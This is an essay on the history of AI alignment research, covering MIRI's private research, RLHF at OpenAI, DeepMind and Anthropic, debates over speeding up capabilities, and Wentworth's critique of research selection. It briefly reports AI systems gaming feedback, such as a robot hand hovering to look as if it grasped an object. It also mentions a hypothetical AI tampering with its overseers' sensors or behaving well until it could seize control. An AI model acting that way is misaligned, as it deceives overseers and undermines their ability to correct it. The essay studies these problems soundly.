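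Ngo was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, while he worked in engineering, forecasting and policy. He took it up only around 2024, without a strong background in mathematics. He accepts that he could now be accused of promoting his own work. But his interest in the field came after his argument about what the world needs, so he did not drift into it out of interest.

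He argues that science advances when new concepts replace the old way of seeing a subject, and that good new concepts are hard to recognise at the time. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for such concepts. He doesn't expect researchers to build an AI out of logic and proofs. In *What just happened?* he hopes that understanding intelligence could help people align neural networks that others have built without that understanding.

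One sceptic thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and that studying human minds would be more relevant. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or living things before Darwin. Another participant added that very little effort had gone into finding such a theory compared with deep learning. These are fair replies to the claim that such a theory is impossible. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often people who look for such theories find them. Ngo also concedes that some fields have stayed complicated.

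The participants also disagreed about the work's drawbacks. It was cheap, since MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year in 2016. Open Philanthropy didn't think MIRI was generally drawing researchers away from places where they would have done more for safety. Ngo adds that a plan that begins with theory fails safely, because if researchers never find the theory, nobody has built anything dangerous. One of his readers similarly said that MIRI's attempt hadn't made the world's position significantly worse, whereas some writers the reader admired thought that funding OpenAI had.

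But a successful theory might do harm. Another reader asked for an example of an insight from agent foundations that would help with alignment without also helping people build more powerful machines. Ngo believes the field helps alignment much more than capabilities, but he acknowledges that he still has to explain why. If the objection is right, the field's mathematics becomes less safe to publish as it becomes more relevant to real AI.

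### Private research, and an admission of failure

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme alongside agent foundations. It wanted to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors, with something whose workings people could understand from the start. The staff wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in Haskell, a programming language that mathematicians tend to like, and MIRI set out to hire engineers.

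In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others could learn from what happened (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

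Researchers who kept their results private gave up a good deal of recognition, since nobody could cite the work and it did little to help them find their next job. Keeping results private also made it harder for MIRI to satisfy Open Philanthropy, which had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate. People who mainly wanted academic standing would have fought a rule that kept their results private, so the rule is strong evidence against the view that researchers drifted toward technical work to advance their careers.

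It is much weaker evidence against drift by interest, because someone who works on puzzles for pleasure can enjoy them just as much in private, with fewer critics. Soares said that what united most of MIRI's staff, apart from wanting humanity to survive, was probably "a taste for getting our understanding of the foundations of the universe right". Many had this taste before they joined, and until recently MIRI had hired only people whose taste in research was extremely close to its own. Soares was also excited about the new programme, and wrote that none of them expected it to die soon and that some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems.

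Two years later MIRI announced that this programme, by then its main research effort, had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as the priority. Because the work was private, MIRI could have reported steady progress for years without any outsider being able to show that it was failing. MIRI also still had funding, as Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant had some weeks left to run. The two men weren't leaving for something more glamorous. A defender of MIRI later described them as discouraged and without a new research direction promising enough to spend their own time on.

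MIRI's leaders had chosen the work themselves, they liked it and no one was forcing them to stop, but they gave it up because they no longer believed it would succeed. This is the best evidence that they had kept their purpose, since people who work on something for its own sake don't need to believe it will succeed.

After the admission, Garrabrant and others still continued the older mathematical work on agent foundations. It was further from any application than the programme that had failed, so a critic could say that the purest puzzles survived. But MIRI no longer relied on either line of research to save the world, and it eventually put public argument ahead of research, as Malo (2024) announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader welcomed the change but wondered how staff whom MIRI had probably recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment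 would manage work that needed quite different skills.

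## 2015 to 2022: alignment research becomes machine learning inside AI companies

While MIRI looked for an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks, other researchers tried to make those methods safe. The most influential was Paul Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had worked on some of MIRI's mathematics. He and several others took jobs at AI companies. By the end of 2022, people from this group had helped build ChatGPT and its first rivals. Critics now treat this as the clearest case of people speeding up the arrival of the AI they feared.

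### The case for working with ordinary methods

Christiano named the approach in a 2016 essay, "Prosaic AI Alignment". He thought people might build general AI in a way "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", by training larger versions of known neural networks for longer. If that happened, nobody would know how to give the AI the right aims, and building it might not teach them how. Researchers could start on this problem at once because the methods already existed.

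Christiano disagreed with people who thought nobody could do useful safety work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. He answered that they might already know. He also disagreed with MIRI's researchers, who thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible and that people first had to understand intelligence far more deeply. Ngo reads both views as giving worried people a reason to build advanced AI themselves, either to have something to study or to put it on better foundations. Christiano was looking for a way to work on safety without doing that.

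In 2018 Christiano argued that AI would improve gradually, with increasingly capable systems appearing for years before a superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a sudden jump. If Christiano was right, researchers could learn something about strong systems by experimenting on weak ones. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of what followed, thinks events have borne out both this forecast and the idea that ordinary methods might be enough.

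"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and two others, turned this outlook into a list of research topics. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on dirt, or shut off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might push a wet mop into a socket while experimenting, and what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. It also can't ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a little feedback to throw away sweet wrappers but not telephones. This problem became known as scalable oversight.

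"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided superintelligence, on the grounds that accidents could be discussed without it. An engineer who found talk of extinction silly could work on any of the paper's five problems. This brought in many capable people, and it also meant that someone could now do AI safety without holding the aim that had led to the field.

Ngo now thinks it was a significant mistake to push alignment researchers to put their ideas in machine learning terms, as he and Open Philanthropy had both done. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he recalls that even "giving an AI an instruction in natural language" made little sense to machine learning researchers, for whom an AI's goal was whatever its reward function specified. Alignment researchers spent years recasting their ideas in terms these colleagues would accept, and sometimes confused themselves.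 He concedes that the contact made alignment researchers more precise, and that at least one idea, about what models can infer from scattered training data, may have led to interesting experiments because it was put in machine learning terms.

### How people's choices train a machine

Reinforcement learning needs a score. A chess program gets one from the rules, but nobody can write a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the score from people. The program attempts a task twice, and a person picks the better attempt. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score r that predicts these choices:

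P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A and B score the same, the reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point more, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is about 73 per cent, and if A scores three points more, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the person chose B when A had the higher score, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score attempts that nobody has looked at, and the program practises using those scores as it would use the rules of chess to tell whether it had won.

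Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that an AI system could learn a task from human judgments. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. In another trial, a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person watching as if the hand were holding the object.

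A program can therefore learn to look good instead of doing well, and for language models engineers guard against the worst of this with a penalty. They train the model to maximise

r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) ÷ P_old(answer))

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give that answer, and β sets how strictly the new model has to stay close to the old one. Without the penalty, the model drifts towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI measured this in 2020 on a model that wrote summaries: when it pushed too hard for a high score, people liked the summaries less. Yudkowsky praised the researchers for realising that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and measuring how much.

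Christiano saw RLHF as a first step, because it fails when people can't tell good work from bad. Three proposals for the next step were circulating by about 2018. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI and combines the answers. A new AI learns to imitate this whole process, and the person then repeats it with copies of the new AI. Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI proposed debate, in which two AIs criticize each other's answers and a human judge only has to follow the argument. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed using AIs trained on simpler tasks to help people judge harder ones.

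RLHF reached the market before any of these did. In 2020, OpenAI finished GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a person who asked it a question might get back a list of similar questions. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers, which the model learned to imitate in a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. OpenAI published the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

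OpenAI's sentence compares the smaller model with the original GPT-3, which had not had supervised fine-tuning. Ngo quotes it with an insertion saying that the larger model had already been fine-tuned this way, which would mean that RLHF had beaten imitation. The mistake is understandable, because the paper's main chart scores every model by how often the contractors preferred it to a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning. The chart gives Ngo's claim some support, since RLHF does better there than imitation alone at the same size. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that the models had trained on the preferences of the same contractors who judged them. Ngo later accepted that allowing for this could shrink the hundredfold advantage considerably.

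### Ngo's charge

Alignment researchers had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities. In his 2026 series *What just happened?*, Ngo uses this history to argue that a small number of them instead scaled up language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, made them pleasant to talk to, and called much of this alignment research until the term meant very little. He says the engineering behind InstructGPT differs little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more powerful AI would have done.

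He isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to add up effects on that scale. But he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have much power. He uses "pessimization" to mean pushing toward the opposite of those goals, even if the result isn't as bad as possible.

Ngo was part of the history he describes. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as a former research engineer at DeepMind and the designer of a course on AI safety. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked there with Leike and another colleague on training virtual characters to follow spoken-style instructions. He moved to OpenAI in 2021. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he went, and that while there he was no more willing than his colleagues to criticise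 the company in public. He therefore knows some of the events first-hand, but for much of the rest he relied on friends' recollections and two books. He also has an interest in telling a story that makes his later choices look wise.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's decisive step was to make its models larger. Ngo reports that Amodei, who led the safety team, pushed for this from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and defended it partly as a way to help alignment. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving later described the same reasoning among the engineers, who had struggled to get models to follow instructions and so decided to make them stronger. Amodei then led the expansion of GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted OpenAI to stay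 ahead of China.

The safety researchers disagreed on this. In *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Christiano, Amodei and Irving favoured the aggressive scaling that set off the race. But Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed it inside OpenAI. Ngo still blames him for keeping the disagreement private. People took Christiano's good judgement as a sign that OpenAI's plans were sound, and Ngo could find only one public comment by him on the company from those years, an endorsement of its safety team.

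Ngo has withdrawn his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws even though it would plainly speed up the field. The paper, which OpenAI published in 2020, showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. This gave rivals reason to think that spending more money would probably produce better models. Ngo had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as senior author. Readers then pointed out that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed releasing it.

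ChatGPT grew out of another safety project, WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems" and the inventor of the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT, was working on it in 2021. Ngo remembers him justifying the project by saying that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web" because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

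Another OpenAI researcher did not find the honesty argument convincing. He replied to Ngo that he had told everyone involved at the time that it was "obviously not a good theory of impact". He had chosen to study how models exploit a flawed score. He no longer thinks that work helped alignment much, but he is confident it did nothing for capabilities. He also says he pushed hard for an independent research group to keep quiet about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers from a model by having it reason step by step. People who were worried about AI could therefore see the problem and act on it, and some gave up credit to do so.

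### Gopher, Sparrow and a laboratory for alignment

DeepMind came late to language models and paid little attention to GPT-2. Its leaders, especially Demis Hassabis, expected progress to come from new algorithms and from agents that learn by acting in an environment. Shane Legg, the co-founder most concerned about risk, had set up a safety team and a secretive team to work directly on general AI. For a while, the secretive team was building a virtual world where creatures would hunt and eat one another.

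According to Mallaby, Irving changed this when he moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. He couldn't say what he knew of OpenAI's unreleased models, but he urged his new colleagues to do better and argued in a paper that language already contains much of what people have learned from the physical world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as an advance in aligning dialogue agents. Hassabis had thought RLHF too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

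Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", set the goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. The paper argued that earlier alignment research had been speculative or had studied narrow systems or small parts of the problem, because no general and capable AI had been available to study. Now that one was available, it argued, anyone who did not tackle the problem directly needed "a good excuse for not doing so".

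Ngo finds this close to absurd, because Anthropic was building an assistant so that it would have one to correct. That assistant was the predecessor of Claude. Anthropic next published its own work on RLHF, and then Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's judgements replace many of the human ones. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as preparation for better ways for people to check an AI's work. Ngo says that, roughly speaking, these better ways never came, and that he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI that were more principled, neither of which got far.

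He also thinks that "harmless" widened the meaning of alignment in another direction. The main examples in Anthropic's paper concerned offensive or biased remarks rather than human extinction. One reader wondered whether the problem itself partly explained this, since a method that stops a model from writing pornography may later stop it from explaining how to make a biological weapon.

Some measurements support the claim that the categories have blurred. The paper "Safetywashing" found that about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with a model's general capabilities, according to its authors in the discussion of Ngo's post. These included benchmarks for how well a model satisfies human preferences. A company could therefore report progress on safety just because it had trained a more capable model.

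### The overhang

People who worked on such projects often said that faster progress now would make later progress less dangerous by reducing the overhang, the unused stock of things AI needs, such as computer chips, investment or easy improvements. If researchers hold back while this stock grows, somebody may eventually use it all at once, and AI would jump from harmless to dangerous before anyone could react. Christiano compared neglected language models to "dry tinder". He thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He also thought the world would be safer if training the decisive model cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

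Suppose that AI becomes nearly dangerous at a tenth of the computing power that makes it dangerous. If companies start early and increase their computing power tenfold every two years, they might reach the nearly dangerous stage in 2026 and the dangerous one in 2028. If they instead wait until chips are cheap and rivals are eager, they might increase it tenfold in a single year and reach the two stages in 2029 and 2030. Waiting delays the danger by two years but leaves one year, instead of two, to study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. Starting early is better only if a year of research at the nearly dangerous stage is worth much more than a year of earlier research.

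Ngo's main objection is that people used the argument to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to. A researcher who improved algorithms assumed that chips would remain scarce, while someone who raised investment assumed that ideas would remain scarce. If safety-minded people find reasons to hurry every input, no bottleneck will be left to slow progress later. He also thinks the simplest model of progress is usually right, in which earlier work lets other people build on it earlier. Christiano himself had argued that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, so early gains would compound.

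Sam Altman gave Ngo a personal reason for distrust. In 2022 or 2023, Ngo heard him argue that fast progress in algorithms would use up an overhang of chips. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have created the overhang he claimed to be preventing.

One defender replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which accepted that capabilities work brings powerful AI sooner but held that each further step takes longer when the world has fewer chips. The defender said this would be true even if AI ended up improving itself through software alone, because the software would still need chips to run on. This is a good correction, but the same defender admitted that impressive AI attracts investment in hardware, which could undo the benefit. Another participant thought the timing had turned out about as badly as it could, since self-improvement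 now looked likely to begin just as spending on chips was rising fastest. A third, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, said recent events were reasonable evidence against it. He doubted that four more years of ordinary improvement in chips would have made AI advance much faster if it had started later.

In the example, these events mean the world started early and then sped up anyway, so it lost the earlier years without gaining a longer period at the end.

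### Christiano's defence and Habryka's answer

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, in "Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research". He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to fail, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well only until it could seize control. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on the harder versions before they had the basic one running. He didn't claim that progress on RLHF was in itself progress on alignment.

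He thought the harm was small because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for products at the time, and others would have become more likely to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to its progress to be small too. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to OpenAI giving the public an easy-to-use assistant when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

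Oliver Habryka of LessWrong disagreed about ChatGPT, which he thought had brought a great deal of money and competition into AI. He also thought RLHF had been an important part of making it a product people wanted. Christiano answered that people would have discovered the models' abilities soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He could see why someone might call the launch destructive, but he wouldn't attribute all the investment that followed to it.

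Ngo sides with Habryka. Besides the InstructGPT result, he cites the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing early in 2023, which he says had no RLHF. The chatbot sometimes threatened users or declared its love for them, which is evidence that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use. But Microsoft launched it anyway, and a great many people wanted to try it, which fits Christiano's view that demand didn't depend on RLHF. Ngo's stronger complaint is that the first version of Christiano's defence, published two months after ChatGPT's launch, didn't mention ChatGPT, and that Christiano didn't discuss his own field's best-known result on how much RLHF improves a model.

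### What would have happened otherwise

Several of Ngo's readers thought there was a simpler explanation than self-deception. One suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that telling people how important general AI would be was bound to make some of them race to build it. On this view, even a well-run community might have ended up with about the same ratio of capabilities progress to alignment progress, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

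The fullest reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight. He recognised himself in Ngo's account of Christiano and said he would have made the same choices. He agreed that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own. But he objected that Ngo had listed the downsides and assumed the benefits were close to nothing. Marks could easily imagine a worse present, in which AI systems reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, caused far more havoc, or were useless for tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating another AI's behaviour. He thought that building AI out of language models had probably helped with all three problems.

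He also defended Christiano for working on RLHF before debate. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to succeed, they couldn't have told whether the arguments had helped or only the human judgements that came with them. But Marks agreed with Ngo that the arguments about overhangs looked bad or half-baked in hindsight.

Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He declined to estimate what would have happened otherwise. He thought nobody could do this reliably, so people could always use such estimates to justify what they wanted to do. He proposed treating arguments that rely on them as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown integrity in other ways, for example by publicly opposing an employer. One participant objected that such a strict rule would forbid a good deal of valuable work, and that anyone who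 calls the arguments rationalisations has to show that they are bad. Showing this requires some estimate of the harms, which Ngo doesn't supply.

Ngo's own argument also relies on a counterfactual. The people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each believed that somebody else would build chatbots if they didn't. Ngo points out that in all three cases this was largely other people worried about alignment, so each group could cite another's work as the reason its own made no difference. This is his best point, and the careers of Amodei and Irving support it. But it doesn't show that the rest of the industry would have made no progress without them. Google, Meta and many universities had large research groups with no particular interest in extinction risk. One reader guessed that the community had sped up AI development by two to four years at most, and no one in the discussion offered a better-supported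 figure.

Marks also argued that progress on alignment will inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are failures of alignment. Another commenter went further and said that a company can't deploy a model it can't align. Other participants replied that if companies need the work for their own purposes, they will do it anyway, so a researcher who cares about extinction should work on problems that no customer will pay to solve.

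### How much power the researchers had

Other critics thought Ngo had overrated what the community could do. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, there were perhaps 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 staff were researchers on the scalable alignment team. One critic asked what a group of this size could have won. If it takes half the staff to win a dispute inside a company, and 5 per cent share the concern, the minority can't impose a pause, however honest and brave its members are, and may do better to recruit.

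Seven researchers can't hold back a company of 400, let alone an industry. But a few people can develop a method that everyone else copies, and Irving seems to have done a great deal to turn DeepMind towards language models. Ngo's account is therefore much stronger as a history of what particular people did than as a claim that the community could have prevented the race. He answers the charge of powerlessness by arguing that people who took general AI seriously early produced far more progress in capabilities than equally clever colleagues who didn't, even when that was not their aim.

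### The form of drift

The evidence fits reversal better than the other forms of the claim. Some of the people who meant to advance alignment ahead of capabilities scaled the models, adapted the training method and helped build the first successful products, years before most of the industry was trying. One participant in the discussion separated two versions of the charge. The narrower version is that they failed at their declared plan of keeping alignment ahead, which is hard to deny at least for OpenAI's scaling work. The broader version, that the world is less safe than if none of them had worked on AI, remains unproven because it depends on how soon others would have done the same work and how much the safety work has helped.

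A change of beliefs explains much of this shift. Christiano explained in 2016 why ordinary methods might produce general AI, and over the following years those methods came much closer to doing so. He pursued RLHF as the start of a longer programme, and researchers later studied the harder problems, though less than he had hoped. Ngo said that learning Yudkowsky had praised the early work on summaries moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight".

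Ngo also takes it as a sign of insincerity that some researchers at the three companies called language models a safer path to general AI than reinforcement learning, then pioneered reinforcement learning on language models. This evidence is weaker than he suggests. A short course of RLHF on a model that has learned from human writing is quite different from training an agent by trial and error from scratch, and someone might reasonably fear the second more.

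Interest in the work itself probably played a part. A commenter who remembers Amodei taking up machine learning describes him coding late into the night and saying that he might be really good at it. The commenter finds this a more believable motive than calculations about overhangs. Liking the work doesn't show that Amodei had stopped caring about the danger, though it would have made a convenient argument easier to accept. Ngo's own confession supports the explanation that people drifted because of their careers, and his critics said more about the incentives behind that drift.

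Some of the people most responsible for this change later left the companies. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, went from OpenAI to a small organisation for alignment theory, an unlikely move for people who mainly wanted money or influence. Ngo replies that after a few years at a famous company there is less to gain by staying. Irving left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He still thought that the safety benefits of working inside a laboratory in many cases outweighed the risk of speeding up AI, but he had found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

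## 2017 to 2024: status, careers and identity in a growing field

Most people who entered the field after 2017 still had to build a reputation, unlike Christiano, Hilton and Irving, who were already well known when they left the big AI companies. The newcomers often had only a short grant or a few months in a training programme in which to do it. They could read about the danger, find a mentor, publish and get a job without leaving the two communities, so other members' opinions of them mattered a great deal. Most of the evidence about how this affected their choice of work comes from people describing themselves or guessing about others. The few systematic studies mostly describe the community without measuring anyone's choices.

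### Who stays in the field

John Wentworth, a theorist who studies how minds form concepts, gave the best-known account in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He retold the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were doing the same, working on problems they could solve instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He referred doubters to earlier essays rather than arguing for this at length. He set out to explain how the field had got there, and apologised for speculating about other researchers' thinking.

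His main explanation holds even if everyone is hardworking and sincere. In it, two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months to try alignment research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when a false answer would satisfy the person asking. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate between AIs and gets a small working result, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress but have trouble judging whether his work will help anyone survive.

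An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers enter the field in the same year, and 50 choose hard problems and 50 choose tractable ones. Each year, 30 per cent of those on hard problems and 80 per cent of those on tractable ones stay. After two years, the numbers left are:

hard problems: 50 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5

tractable problems: 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32

About 88 per cent of the people who remain (32 ÷ 36.5) are doing tractable work, although nobody's aim has changed. Even if 80 of the 100 had started on hard problems, 64 per cent of those remaining would be doing tractable work.

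Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, in which case this selection would do no harm. He gives no figures for how many people leave each kind of problem, so the real effect could be much weaker than in this example.

He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, the head of an AI company, called Sam, wants to win the race and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's can allow it if interpreted loosely, so Sam adopts Paul's. The version that spreads through the company then favors racing even more than Paul does. This fits Ngo's account of Christiano at OpenAI, though Sam could also have chosen Paul's view because he found it more convincing.

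### Flinching

Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything, because he saw newcomers turn to easier problems before anyone had rewarded or discouraged them. His third character, Carol, also works on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that people see nothing wrong and get no feedback for correcting it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier.

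According to Wentworth, people come up with the excuse afterwards. Carol may say that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with nearer-term systems that can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends act as though her work is useful. He says someone who loses an argument about one excuse will promptly find another.

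This theory is hard to apply because a researcher who flinches and one who has sensibly chosen a first step may do and say the same things. MIRI also simplified its problems, for instance by assuming a computer the size of Jupiter, to get at what it considered the hard part. Judging whether Carol has flinched requires knowing whether work on her easier problem will help solve the harder one, and she and Wentworth disagree about that.

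In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader asked whether people really behave like Carol, since pointing out a new difficulty tends to win respect. Another answered that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. These are impressions, and the third reader wasn't a researcher in the field.

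A junior researcher gave more useful testimony about his own behaviour. He felt pushed to produce one paper after another, and was much happier after he stopped. He would have stopped sooner if he hadn't depended on short grants, which made visible progress important. But he thought one good paper was well worth the effort, because it showed that a person could do the work and made the next opportunity easier to get. His account supports the idea that funding shaped what he did, and also shows why a newcomer might reasonably go along with the pressure to publish for a while.

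A physics student who feared that AI would kill everyone asked the same readers how to help. He was considering MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, but worried that he would end up working on easy problems instead of important ones. One reader recommended it as a way to hear the arguments for different kinds of research, and said he could drop a useless project afterwards. Another thought the programme would use up his energy and surround him with people who expected a certain kind of work, so that he would soon be choosing topics to please a funder. A supporter of the programme disagreed about the value of mentors but accepted part of the criticism. He wanted some newcomers to have one or two years of unconditional funding, without a six-month deadline.

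That would help people like Alice, but if good work can take years to produce anything visible, a funder can't easily tell someone who is merely stuck from someone like Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. One commenter suggested that researchers should at least publish their failures, so that others would hear about more than the successes.

### The replies to Wentworth

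Wentworth mostly blamed effective altruist student clubs, which he thought recruited ordinary science students who lacked the skill to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, mainly because they know many mathematical tools to try on a new problem. A commenter weakened the case against the clubs with figures from MATS, reporting that only about 20 per cent of recent participants had been undergraduates and that student groups came well down the list of places where applicants had heard of MATS.

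Another commenter had better evidence for Wentworth's general suspicion, a syllabus that anyone could check. BlueDot, which runs a popular introductory course, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three-fifths of its short course on why alignment is difficult was articles about RLHF and a variant that uses AI feedback. This syllabus would steer newcomers towards the methods that companies already use.

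Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, accused Wentworth of comparing the field with an impossible ideal. He recalled that many experts on language had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that would never lead to understanding, and held that view well after the networks began to succeed. Safety work that looks shallow could turn out to matter too. Gao also thought that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway.

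Wentworth accepted that last point but thought alignment was worse off, because the poor work was also the work that spread. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws when it came out. The two then agreed about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth said it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This is a substantial concession, because interpretability was one of the most fashionable subjects for newcomers, so he evidently did not consider all the popular work worthless.

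Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Christiano published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, and one critic inferred that most people's views of the problem must be wrong. A researcher who takes on what seems to be the hard problem may therefore spend years on something irrelevant, and the critic guessed that this had been as common as streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy to work on). Another commenter called theoretical work "a castle in the clouds" and thought the community's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models.

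Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth praised, but he answered Wentworth's essay with a parody about a physicist called John who has to keep reminding himself that only physicists do real work. A year later, one reviewer of the essay thought it was mostly a complaint that other people's taste in research differed from Wentworth's. Another found much of it insightful but objected to his demand that people face the big problem directly, and thought someone with well-developed taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, choosing a problem because it is absorbing may sometimes serve the mission well, and drift caused by such interest would be harder to recognise than its critics suppose.

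### No credit for holding back

Readers commenting on one of the essays in Ngo's *What just happened?* discussed what a person gains by holding back. Jan Kulveit leads a small group in Prague that studies systems of many agents. At its first retreat, in early 2023, members saw several fairly obvious ways to get more out of language models, such as giving a model space to think, the way a person uses a whiteboard. They wrote nothing about these ideas and continued their theoretical work.

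Kulveit believes that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, and he says one gets "~zero credit for steps not taken."

He also pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. People listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Someone with more foresight would never have joined, and would have had trouble getting noticed. Kulveit added that this applied to Ngo too, whose years at DeepMind and OpenAI had brought him readers and the money to work on what he liked. Ngo agreed that this was a reason to be more sceptical of him and his advice.

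Wentworth thought Kulveit was missing the obvious. Wentworth himself could probably earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but he wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted a few million dollars. He suspected that anyone who could weigh up the lost money and fame without feeling the same way was already looking for an excuse.

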